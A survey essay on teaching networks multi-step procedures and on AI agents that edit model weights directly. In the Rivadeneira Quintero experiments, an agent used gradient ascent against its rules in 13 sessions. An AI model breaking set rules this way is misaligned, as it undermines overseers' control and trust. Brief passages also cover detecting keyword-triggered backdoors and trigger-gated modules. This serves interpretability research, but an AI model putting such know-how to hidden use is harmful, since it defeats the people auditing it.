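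How the ability develops during ordinary training is less clear. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of public text. The test was only seven sentences long and asked for a person's year of birth, which depended on another person's. Most models scored close to chance. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Without background text, every model answered one-step questions correctly at least 99.1% of the time. According to the paper, larger models trained on more data may do better, and Greenblatt's results support this.

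Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning, but they sometimes could if one was a real fact. Perhaps the original training stored the real facts in more layers, or in a form that more layers could use. Either way, a model may be good at combining facts it already knows and still fail with facts that a developer has just added.

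### What predicts success on longer inputs

A network can learn a procedure perfectly for the lengths in its training data and fail on longer ones. *ALTA* offers a way to predict this from the program that the network is supposed to follow. Take the parity of a whole string, with up to 20 bits in training and 21 to 40 in the test. Three programs all solve the training problems:

- A counting program finds the total number of ones and has rules for each possible total. It needs a single layer. The rules for totals above 20 have no effect in training, so training doesn't determine them. A network that learns this program should handle a 40-bit string with 15 ones but fail on one with 25.
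- A program with numbered positions carries a running answer from position 1 to position 2 and onwards. Training never uses position 21 or above, so the network should fail on all longer strings.
- A program with relative positions takes the running answer from whichever position is immediately to the left. Short strings already use all its rules, so it should work at any length if the network can run enough layers.

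A program is minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition within a rule, would change its output on some training input. To make a prediction, researchers remove the rules and conditions that aren't needed to produce the same outputs on the training set, then test the remaining program on longer inputs. All three predictions were correct for networks trained on the programs' intermediate values as well as their answers.

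The theory covers only the MLP weights, and the experiments took the attention weights from the compiler. If a program is minimal, its compiled MLP weights are a local optimum in the sense that a small change to any one of them increases the regularised loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this optimum.

Transformers trained only on inputs and answers, without the intermediate values, behaved like the counting program, even when they had shared layers and enough depth to use relative positions. Training seems to have favoured the program that needs the fewest layers. It did not favour the program with the fewest rules, since the minimal counting program has 31 rules and the one with relative positions has 7.

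The same happened on SCAN, a benchmark in which models turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program that *ALTA* compiled solved every example, and its minimal version still generalised perfectly to the hardest test sets. Trained transformers did poorly on these, even with 256 layers for reading the command and 256 for writing the actions. The minimality test checks whether the training data uses every part of a program. To predict success on longer inputs, we also need to know whether training will produce that program.

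Writing out the steps doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) describes sharp drops in accuracy when a problem needs more steps than usual, even for the most advanced models of the time. For example, multiplying a 3-digit number by an 8-digit one takes the same skill as multiplying two 2-digit numbers, but more repetitions. The paper traces many errors to particular attention heads that promote a wrong intermediate result. Correcting for these heads while the model ran raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model by an average of 6.8% over seven tasks.

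### Programs as points in a loss landscape

Ideally, a theory would use the structure of programs to predict which one training will produce. One difficulty is that ordinary programs are discrete. There are no tiny steps between them, so gradients and local shape have no meaning. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) gets around this for Turing machines by replacing the fixed symbols of a machine's code with probabilities. Each ordinary program is then a point in a continuous space, and the loss has a shape around that point.

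*Programs as Singularities* (2025) uses this space to connect a program's structure to its LLC, singular learning theory's measure of complexity. It does this using error syndromes, patterns of flipped bits in the code that change the program's output. If a program can correct errors while it runs, many small patterns of flipped bits don't change its output, and this puts an upper limit on its LLC.

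For example, suppose two symbols in the code are wrong with small probabilities a and b, and the loss is the square of the probability of a wrong output. If either error spoils the output, the loss is about (a + b)². The region where this is below ε is a triangle with area ε/2, which is proportional to ε, so the LLC is 1. If the program can correct one error but not two, the loss is a²b². The region where this is below ε has area roughly √ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the LLC is 1/2. Both programs give the same outputs when their code is intact, but the one that corrects errors counts as simpler, even if its code is longer.

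The shape of the loss also reflects other kinds of structure, such as independence between the parts of a machine's code that process separate parts of its input. *Programs as Singularities* shows this through worked examples, since there is no general definition of a program's internal structure to compare the geometry with.

Using these results to make predictions about neural networks would require a similar account for transformers, whose weights aren't the code of a Turing machine, and a theory of how training moves through the landscape. The LLC helps determine how probable a solution is after n examples, but gradient descent can miss a far more probable solution, as hidden parity illustrates. A network that guesses has a loss of log 2 per example, so after 100 examples the correct solution is about 2¹⁰⁰/100ᵈ times as probable as guessing, where d is the difference in their LLCs. Even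 if d is 10, the correct solution is about ten billion times as probable. But with 30 bits and ten hidden positions, 100 examples give gradient descent almost no indication of where that solution is.

A predictive theory would therefore have to identify the partial solutions that lower the loss during training and estimate how much data the network needs to get from each one to the next. A good test would be to calculate, before training, that GPT-2 needs between one and two million questions to learn four-hop chains, or that a transformer will learn parity by counting ones even though a program with fewer rules would work on inputs of any length.

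## Training a network to follow prescribed intermediate steps

Parity with ten hidden positions becomes easy to learn if every training example includes the running parity after each position. The same approach works for other tasks, as long as someone knows the intermediate steps and can put them into the training signal. The simplest way to include them is to write them out as text. Stricter methods also prescribe which part of the network holds each intermediate result.

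### From written steps to none

To teach multiplication with written steps, developers put the partial results between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, the model learns to write 48 + 360 before 408. Each step must be small enough for the model to compute at once. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model that split 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40 and got the products right, but gave 43,992 as the total instead of 42,269. The format required it to sum as many as nine numbers without writing any subtotals, and the model's accuracy on multi-digit multiplication was 0%.

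Once a model can solve problems with written steps, training can take the steps away. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, deleted them gradually from the beginning. After removing s of the m tokens, they trained on the loss

−log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, answer | question),

where the zs are the tokens of the written steps. At the end only the answer is left, so the model has to do all the work internally. This is called implicit chain of thought. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 Small when multiplying two numbers of equal length.

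| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Written steps, kept | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For 9-digit numbers, the written steps take 246 tokens, and the model that doesn't write them was 11 times as fast. Earlier, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used the internal vectors of a teacher model that writes out its steps to train a student model that doesn't. This method reached 97% accuracy on 4-digit numbers but 10% on 5-digit ones.

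Gradual removal is fragile. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per epoch, and training on 7-digit numbers failed when they removed 16. Two runs on 9-digit numbers differed only in the random seed, but one succeeded and the other failed. Removing the steps from the end instead of the beginning worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the early steps over all the positions of the question but has only a few positions left for the last steps.

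The results were weaker on school-level word problems. After training with this method, Mistral 7B, the largest model tested, solved 51% without writing out the steps, compared with 38% after training on answers only and 68% with the steps written out. For Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion weights, the method raised accuracy only from 28% to 31%.

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn hidden parity over k of n bits through gradual removal of the intermediate steps. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with n. Their version removes the steps in geometric chunks, so 16 hidden positions take four stages.

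### How a small transformer learns to multiply

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared a network that had learned multiplication with one that hadn't. Both had two layers with four attention heads each, and both trained on 80,800 products of 4-digit numbers. With ordinary training, the network got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer network did no better. When the training examples included intermediate steps that were gradually removed, the two-layer network got every test answer right. In earlier work, a larger model with 2 billion weights reached 95% with ordinary training.

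To see what the network has to compute, number the digits from the right, starting at 0. For numbers with digits aᵢ and bⱼ, the running sum for digit k of the answer is

tₖ = Σᵢ₊ⱼ₌ₖ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁,

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous digit. The answer's digit is the remainder of tₖ after division by 10, and the new carry is the whole part of tₖ/10. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then 1 × 3 plus a carry of 1, which is 4. The digits from right to left are 8, 0 and 4, so the answer is 408.

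The middle digits are the hardest because they depend on the most products. In a product of two 4-digit numbers, digit 3 depends on four products of input digits and on a carry from six more. The ordinarily trained network learned digits 0, 1 and 7 quickly and digit 2 later, but it never learned digits 3 to 6. When Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time, its predictions for these digits didn't respond to all the inputs they should depend on.

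The successful network collects the products in two stages. In the first layer, each head attends to one pair of digits at a time and stores information about that pair at the current position. Digit 2, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ as well as the carry. At the position of b₂, one head attends to a₁ and b₁ while another attends to a₀ and b₂. Other positions hold the remaining pairs. Just before the network writes digit 2, heads in the second layer attend to these positions and combine the stored information. Much of the computation therefore happens while the network is still processing the question, which is consistent with the explanation that Deng and colleagues gave for removing the first steps first.

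Bai and colleagues then repaired ordinary training without using any written steps. They attached a linear readout w to two heads in the second layer and added a loss for predicting the running sums:

L = L(answer) + λ · average of (w·h − tₖ)²,

where h is a head's output and λ sets the weight of the second term. The two-layer network now reached 99%. Its first layer collected pairs of digits in a similar way, but one head in its second layer attended to all the necessary digits at once. The extra loss determined which intermediate value the network computed but not how it computed it.

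In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the distance between digits is a problem created by transformers and one-dimensional text, not by multiplication. Wei put the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, where long multiplication needs only repeated steps between neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned the correct single step from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. Repeating that step gave correct answers in every test, with numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Small transformers also learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on larger grids.

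The grid already contains all the products of individual digits, which makes multiplication look easier than it is. Even so, the result shows that a network trained on prescribed steps can get every training step right and still fail to carry out the whole procedure.

### Interchange intervention training

The readout for the running sums makes a value available at a particular place, but later layers don't have to use it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) addresses this by using the interchange intervention, previously a test, as a training method.

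Suppose we want part of the network, P, to hold the sum of the first two numbers in the causal model for three-number addition. One training step works as follows.

1. Pick two inputs, such as 1, 2, 3 (the base) and 4, 5, 6 (the source), and calculate the causal model's answer after the swap, 9 + 3 = 12.
2. Run the network on the source and save the value of P. Then run it on the base with the saved value in P.
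3. Penalise any difference between the network's output and 12, and adjust the weights by gradient descent. The gradient goes back through both runs.

To see why this works, suppose P holds pa + qb and the rest of the network passes (1 − p)a + (1 − q)b + c straight to the output. The output is a + b + c whatever p and q are, so ordinary training has no reason to change them. If the source's first two numbers are a′ and b′, the error after the swap is

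(p − 1)(a′ − a) + (q − 1)(b′ − b).

With p = 1 and q = 0, P holds only the first number, and the second reaches the output by another route. The swapped run then gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 instead of 12, so gradient descent increases q. The error is zero for all pairs of inputs only if p and q are both 1, so that P holds the whole sum. In general, a loss of zero on all pairs guarantees that the network agrees with the causal model on every such swap, but in practice researchers can train on only a sample of the pairs.

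Geiger and colleagues tried this on grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit points to one of the other three, which is the answer. The test grids put digits in positions where they had never appeared during training. The causal model's variables were the four digits, each aligned with one quarter of an early layer of an image network.

| Training | Correct answers on new combinations | Swaps with the correct result |
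|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| With labels for the four digits | 0% | 20.5% |
| With images pasted from other examples | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Interchange intervention training with labels | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Labels alone didn't help, but most of the gain came from swaps that moved a digit's internal representation from one position to another, which gave the network something close to the missing combinations. Pasting images did nearly as well for the same reason, without prescribing any of the network's internal steps.

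In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model with 12 layers, to judge how two sentences are logically related. Both interchange intervention training and extra examples made its answers almost perfect. The internal swaps gave the right results only after interchange intervention training, so the extra examples had taught the behaviour without the prescribed step.

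The method was much less successful at producing action sequences longer than those in training. On a navigation task, it raised accuracy from 6% to 10%, or to 26% when combined with labels. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) replaces the causal model with a larger language model and trains a smaller one to respond to swaps as the larger one does.

### Keeping other parts out of the computation

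Interchange intervention training never swaps values in parts of the network that have no counterpart in the causal model. Suppose two neurons in those parts add a and −a to the output. They cancel on every run, so the method doesn't detect them, although each has a strong effect on its own.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a strict version that also swaps the values of these other parts, one at a time, and requires the answer to stay the same. In the addition example, the correct answer for the base is 6. Swapping only the first of the two neurons would raise the answer by 4 − 1 = 3, to 9, and training would penalise that change.

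InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits, built using strict interchange intervention training. Of these, 85 follow programs compiled by Tracr, and the other follows a simplified version of a circuit for predicting which name completes a sentence. Researchers need models with known circuits to test methods for finding circuits. The networks that Tracr compiles aren't realistic enough because most of their weights are zero, whereas the InterpBench models have weights much like those of ordinary networks.

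The 16 main models passed both kinds of swap on all validation inputs. With the original method, parts outside the circuit often affected the answer. The strict version still allows those parts to contribute a constant, so setting their outputs to zero instead of swapping them could change the answer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean the circuits are not entirely true.

Each InterpBench model has only one task, and training usually took one to eight hours. *MIB* (2025) reports that a similar model with six layers and a residual stream of only 64 entries took 70 hours on a much faster processor. The method doesn't succeed with every program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 more pairs of programs and models and kept the 8 that passed a check of the result. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*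 (2026) uses 84 circuits of this kind to test whether AI agents can work out what each part does.

### Distilling a compiled program into GPT-2

These networks were built for a single task. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, tried to add a program to GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million weights. They compiled the program with Tracr and trained GPT-2 to carry the compiled network's internal values in its own residual stream. The loss had three parts:

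- the usual loss on the task's answers
- the average of 1 − cos(Whᵢ, gᵢ) over the program's layers, where hᵢ is GPT-2's residual stream after layer i, gᵢ is the compiled network's, and W is a trained matrix that converts one to the other
- a penalty for changing next-token probabilities on ordinary web text.

After the last of these layers, they also replaced everything in the residual stream outside the program's subspace with values from another example, to stop GPT-2 from computing the answer elsewhere.

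The three tasks were to check whether brackets of three kinds balance, to add numbers of up to three digits, and to count the letter x in a string of xs and ys. The second column of the next table shows whether the compiled program itself can solve each test.

| Test | Program solves it | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tracr-Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, as in training | Yes | 100% | 99.9% |
| Brackets, with only the last one missing | Yes | 75.3% | 96.6% |
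| Brackets, with a fourth kind added | No | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Addition, as in training | Yes | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Addition, with a carry through every digit | Yes | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| Counting, as in training | Yes | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Counting, with only xs | Yes | 33.3% | 21.9% |
| Counting, with z in place of y | Yes | 3.0% | 4.6% |

The last row is the clearest sign that GPT-2 wasn't running the program. The program counts xs and ignores other letters, so changing y to z shouldn't matter, but it cut accuracy from 99.2% to 4.6%. The good results with brackets are also hard to attribute to the program, since GPT-2 did very well with a fourth kind of bracket that the program can't handle.

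The prescribed values did have some influence. In the bracket task, adding noise to the program's subspace lowered accuracy considerably more than equally strong noise in random directions. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that GPT-2 probably doesn't represent the program's variables correctly on inputs very different from those in training.

Damage to other abilities was small. Accuracy on a next-word test stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original 58.8%, and perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) rose by less than 0.5% on Shakespeare. Scores on a sentiment test changed by −3 to +8 points. These results come from one random seed.

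### Shortcuts beside the prescribed route

A network can also stop using the prescribed steps during training while its accuracy improves. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) reports this for Coconut, a method that gradually replaces written steps with vectors. The model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token.

The task was to read a description of a network of links and decide which of two things can be reached from a starting point. For 405 questions, a small edit to the links reversed the correct answer. Over ten epochs in which vectors replaced more of the written steps, GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. But the share of its correct answers that changed after the edit, as they should have, fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The share was 16.6% for the version with the best validation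 score, compared with 72.5% for a model that wrote out its steps.

The vectors had become almost irrelevant to the answers. In a version of Llama with about 1 billion weights, replacing all of them with noise changed 4.75% of answers at the first measurement and none at the end. In GPT-2, the vectors became more important during training on mathematics problems with numerical answers, but they lost influence when the same problems offered a choice of two answers, so the shortcut may depend on having only two options. Supervising each vector separately made the model respond better to edits in later stages. *SIM-CoT* (2025) also supervises the individual steps and reports more stable training.

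A model can also learn a shortcut alongside correct intermediate steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a similar method, CODI, on tasks that apply a formula repeatedly. On short tasks, the model formed the correct intermediate values, but the last input reached the answer by a separate, almost direct route. On longer tasks, the model computed only some of the later intermediate values or showed no sign of step-by-step computation.

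Gradually removing written steps doesn't prevent such shortcuts, because the loss covers only the remaining text and the answer. This method may work well for multiplication because there is no easy way to guess a long product. Interchange intervention training penalises shortcuts directly, but only when they change the result of a swap used in training.

### Choosing the steps and where they go

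All of these methods require someone to know the algorithm well enough to supply its intermediate results. The stricter ones also require someone to choose where in the network to represent each variable, and a poor choice can make training fail. In the image task, Geiger and colleagues had to align each digit with the part of the layer directly above its image, and later layers didn't work. In BERT, the results were best from layer 6 onwards and worse in the first few layers. The method has no rule for finding the right location, so researchers have to try several.

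If the whole algorithm is known, compiling it is usually better than training. Sah's circuits have exact rules for carrying, whereas Tracr-Injection got fewer than half of the additions with long carries right. Training is more useful when people can specify only part of the computation. In the image task, the causal model specified how to follow the pointer, but the network had to learn to recognise handwritten digits because nobody can write a reliable program for that by hand.

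## AI agents that write weights directly

A compiler needs a finished program and interchange intervention training needs a causal model, but an AI agent can start from a description in words, work out an algorithm and then calculate weights that carry it out. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) brought this approach to wide attention. On 2 November 2026, the four MIT researchers reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could read, write and repair the weights of other networks without gradient descent. They call this weight-space programming. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) contrasts it with older systems in which one network learns by gradient descent to generate another's weights.

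### One name for several experiments

Astra identified what small networks do by reading their weights, wrote new networks that play games, and edited trained networks to correct faults. The edit that got most of the attention changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

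Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that readers of the summary would assume Astra had fixed Qwen just by looking at its weights. Astra's tools varied widely between experiments.

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game that a network plays | 17,000 | The weights as text | 4 of 4 correct |
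| Repair a driving controller that always failed | 172,000 | The weights as text and a recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks for three simple games | 20,000 | A description of each game | Beat a network trained for 500 million steps on one of the three |
| Write a network for Go on a small board | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 batches of test runs | Beat smaller trained networks |
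| Tell which of two language models flatters its users | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| Improve Qwen's mathematics | 800 million | Python and 50 batches of test runs | 7.9% to 48.1% |

Most of these results also come from a single attempt each. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra tried to improve Qwen once with each budget, and that the score reached only 14.1% with 25 batches of test runs instead of 50. Nobody knows how much a second attempt with 50 batches would have differed.

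Takehi and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They published every prompt, reply and piece of code, which let others check what Astra had done. They also wrote that the Qwen edit removed an obstacle and didn't add mathematical ability, and they tested this on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely has the fault that Astra corrected in Qwen. Astra's edits raised Gemma's score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. They were less cautious about the wider claim. According to *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026), Takehi wrote on the day of publication that models may come to treat raw weights "like readable, editable code".

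### Programs in the form of networks

The best agent-written network plays Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. Astra wrote all 20,486 of its weights in a single reply, without running any code. The first layer computes the column where the ball will land, and the second moves the paddle towards it. The network scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a network of the same shape that Takehi and colleagues had trained for 500 million steps. On two other games, Astra's networks each scored 53, while the trained ones scored 55 and 89.

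Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the Breakout experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They suspect the trained network was a weak comparison, because another group reported about 679 points after tuning the same training algorithm, though perhaps under different conditions. To check whether Astra was recalling a network it had seen, they made two new versions of the game, one mirrored left to right and one upside down. Astra's networks for these versions averaged 515 points, while a network it had written for the normal game scored almost nothing on them.

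Astra's original Breakout network has only 815 nonzero weights, and many of those are in the hundreds, so its units work like on/off switches. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate one of Astra's Breakout networks back into Python. Both programs matched the network's move in all 49,189 positions tested. They also show that the network ignores the bricks and just keeps the ball in play.

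Earlier models could write good strategies as code but not as weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 on Breakout, but the networks it wrote scored only about 31. Astra's main advance was therefore translating a program into a network, as a compiler does, although Astra also wrote the program itself.

This approach works much worse when there is no good program to translate. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Training the same network on examples gave 96.7%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, which worked fairly well for 0s and 1s but recognised only about a fifth of the 9s.

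*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with unpublished games. Networks that language models wrote from the rules did better on new levels than the same networks trained on the levels the language models had seen. The written networks came close to the language models' own Python programs but didn't beat them.

The same pattern appears in work on language. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents build whole transformers from scratch. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* reconstructed 21 written transformers that Singh and colleagues had released for language tasks. It found that 99% of their weights were exactly zero and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two.

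### What the edit to Qwen changed

Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the token limit. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, this happened on 93% of the MATH-500 problems before the edit and 33% afterwards.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the method from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one version that made progress and one that went in circles. It ran them through Qwen, averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, and took the difference. The loop direction u is this difference scaled to length 1.

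Astra then edited the output matrices of two MLPs, where each column is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream. The edit changes a column w to

w − α(u·w)u.

With α = 1, this removes the part of w that lies along u. Astra used α = 6, which reverses that part and makes it five times as large. For example, if u is (1, 0) and a column is (0.3, 0.4), the new column is (−1.5, 0.4). A neuron that used to push the model slightly towards looping now pushes it strongly away. Astra changed 64 columns of 1,024 entries in each of the two layers, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

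Like a ROME edit, this adds a rank-one matrix to each weight matrix. The change only shifts the residual stream along u and adds no new steps of mathematical reasoning.

Other researchers soon found simpler ways to get much of the gain:

- Qwen's makers ship the model with its long-form "thinking" mode switched off. In that mode, the original model scores 44–52% with the same token limit, according to an independent test that Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes.
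- Barry let a standard optimisation method, linear programming, choose the columns and the strength of the change. With Astra's loop direction, this scored 51.7% with an eighth as many changed weights, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. With a direction calculated from a simple repetition detector, and so without any help from a language model, it scored 47.8%.
- Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used gradient descent on between 140 and 139,750 weights, training them on Qwen's own correct answers. It took 2 to 9 minutes. The strongest of these edits scored about 46% with the full token limit, while Astra's scored 52.1%. With only 4,096 tokens, however, the trained edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. Combining Astra's edit with the trained one at half strength gave 62.2%.

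*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Astra rediscovered activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to a model's internal values while it runs. The paper also points out that Astra's instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem. I think the paper is right about the method, but Astra still had to diagnose the fault, build the direction and test the result, which is useful work even if a human researcher could have done it.

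Astra found the loop direction in 15 minutes but spent about eight hours searching for which columns to change and how strongly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an editor can find an edit that improves a test score by searching, without understanding the network.

### How well models understand trained weights

Before an agent can change a trained computation, it has to find out how the computation works. Reading small game-playing networks is a limited test of this. The networks in the MIT experiments received a grid with separate, labelled inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, plotted the size of the first layer's weights for each square of the grid. A person can easily recognise most of the games from these plots.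 In Breakout, for example, the weights for the player form a line along the bottom.

In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got a much smaller model to identify networks in the same way. Goworek and colleagues tested this model over many more attempts and found that it named the right game a little under 40% of the time.

Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on games of their own, including a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to stay still. Astra located the nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them.

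Language models were harder still. Without running any code, Astra identified which of two small models had a hidden fault from training in 10 of 10 attempts. The fault made the model write nonsense whenever its input contained a particular keyword, but Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested these skills more systematically with 42 tasks. They limit how often an agent can run the network and check for hidden attempts at training it. Each task's score is

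S = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c).

Here G is how well the agent did the task, D is the damage to other abilities, u is the size of the edit, and c is the amount of computation used, with u and c measured relative to what the task allows. If an edit causes a 10% loss in other abilities, the score falls by a fifth.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the models that attempted every task, scored 0.829 on writing networks but only 0.404 on repairing them. No agent repaired language models nearly as well as gradient descent did. Marasini and colleagues scored runs as zero if they were flagged by their checks but not yet reviewed, so the true scores could be higher.

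Agents also had to tell a blocked ability from a missing one. An edit like the one to Qwen can restore a blocked ability, but the agent has to build a missing one. Looking only at the weights, the three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on these tasks, about the same as guessing.

### Adding heads and neurons behind a gate

Rivadeneira Quintero set out to give small language models abilities they lacked. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, added new attention heads and MLP neurons to the models' existing layers. In 54 of the 55 main sessions that produced a module, it left all of the model's original weights unchanged.

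A gate controls each group of new parts. If h is the residual stream and M(h) is what the new parts compute, the layer adds

g(h) · M(h)

to its usual output. A simple gate is g(h) = max(0, s(h) − θ), where s(h) measures how clearly the trigger is present. If the threshold θ is 0.9 and s(h) is 0.7, the gate is exactly zero, so the new parts add exactly nothing. Many ordinary networks use smooth gates, which would let a small signal through.

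In a typical session, the agent examined how the host model represented the task, designed a circuit, simulated it in ordinary code, wrote it into the model, and tested it. The agent could read weights and do calculations without limit but could run the model only 50 times. Each run could cover up to 512 prompts, or collect the internal values for up to 1,024 texts.

To avoid choosing favourable results afterwards, Rivadeneira Quintero also fixed the test problems, the criteria for success and the sentences for reporting each outcome before the first session. The agent never saw the test problems. It could ask for its accuracy on a separate set of hidden problems, but it couldn't see those problems either. Once the modules were finished, each was run on the test problems once.

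The agent wasn't allowed to use backpropagation or fit weights to the answers of practice problems. An audit traced every new weight back to the code that calculated it. In 21 of the 55 sessions, the agent used small numerical searches to set some of the design constants, and in 13 of those sessions it used a form of gradient ascent, which technically broke the rules. None of the searches used the answers to the tasks, and sessions without searches did just as well.

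### How an addition module works

The simplest task was "What is a + b? Reply with only the final number." Both numbers had the same length, from 1 to 30 digits, but the agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits. One of the modules, which has 330 neurons and 90 attention heads in six layers, works as follows.

1. At the token that marks the start of the model's answer, one head checks whether the word "Reply" is at the expected distance. This opens the gate.
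2. Other heads measure the length of the numbers. The module needs this because rotary positions give only distances, and the distance from the answer to a particular digit depends on how long the numbers are.
3. In the next layer, heads use the length to adjust how far back they look. They fetch the two digits that belong to the current column.
4. Two further layers work out whether a carry comes into this column.
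5. The last layer calculates (a + b + c) mod 10, where a and b are the two digits and c is the carry, and raises the score of that digit as the next token.

The carry is the difficult part because the model writes its answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left. The module therefore has to know the carry before it has written any of the digits on the right. It sorts the columns into those that generate a carry, because their digits add up to 10 or more, and those that pass one on, because their digits add up to exactly 9. If gᵢ and pᵢ are 1 when column i does the first or the second, the carry into column k is

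cₖ = gₖ₋₁ or (pₖ₋₁ and gₖ₋₂) or (pₖ₋₁ and pₖ₋₂ and gₖ₋₃) or …

The module can evaluate all of these terms at once, but it looks back over only a limited number of columns. In 4567 + 5438, the columns add up to 9, 9, 9 and 15 from left to right, so the carry from the last column travels to the front and the answer is 10005. A module that looked back only three columns would miss that carry at the front and leave out the leading 1.

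This is why a run of five to eight such columns can break the real modules. With random digits, each column has only a one in ten chance of adding up to 9. If a module fails after five, roughly one in 8,000 random 30-digit problems would trigger the failure, so the sealed test's 3,000 problems, most of them shorter, would usually contain none. Despite the perfect test scores, someone who knows about the limit can easily write a problem that breaks a module.

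The ten modules also differ a lot, with between 248 and 6,358 neurons, although all came from the same description of the task. As with trained networks, specifying the behaviour did not determine the circuit.

### Multiplication and reasoning puzzles

Multiplication modules are larger, and one adds 100 heads and 6,252 neurons to the first 12 of the host's 28 layers. The agent built five modules in Qwen2.5-1.5B and five in Gemma-3-1B. It could run the model only on numbers of up to 6 digits, but all ten modules solved every sealed problem, with numbers of up to 20 digits. At lengths the original models couldn't handle, LoRAs trained on as many examples as the agent could test scored 1.3% in Qwen and 2.1% in Gemma. Deng and colleagues had trained GPT-2 Small to multiply 9-digit numbers, but only by supplying written steps and gradually removing them.

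The agent also wrote modules for puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks:

- In "tracking shuffled objects", people swap objects and the model must say who ends up with which. There are versions with three, five and seven objects.
- In "web of lies", each person says whether the previous one lies, and the model must decide whether the last one tells the truth. The modules count the words about lying and check whether the total is even.
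- In "navigate", the model must decide whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start. One module keeps track of the direction as a number modulo 4 and checks whether all the movements cancel out.
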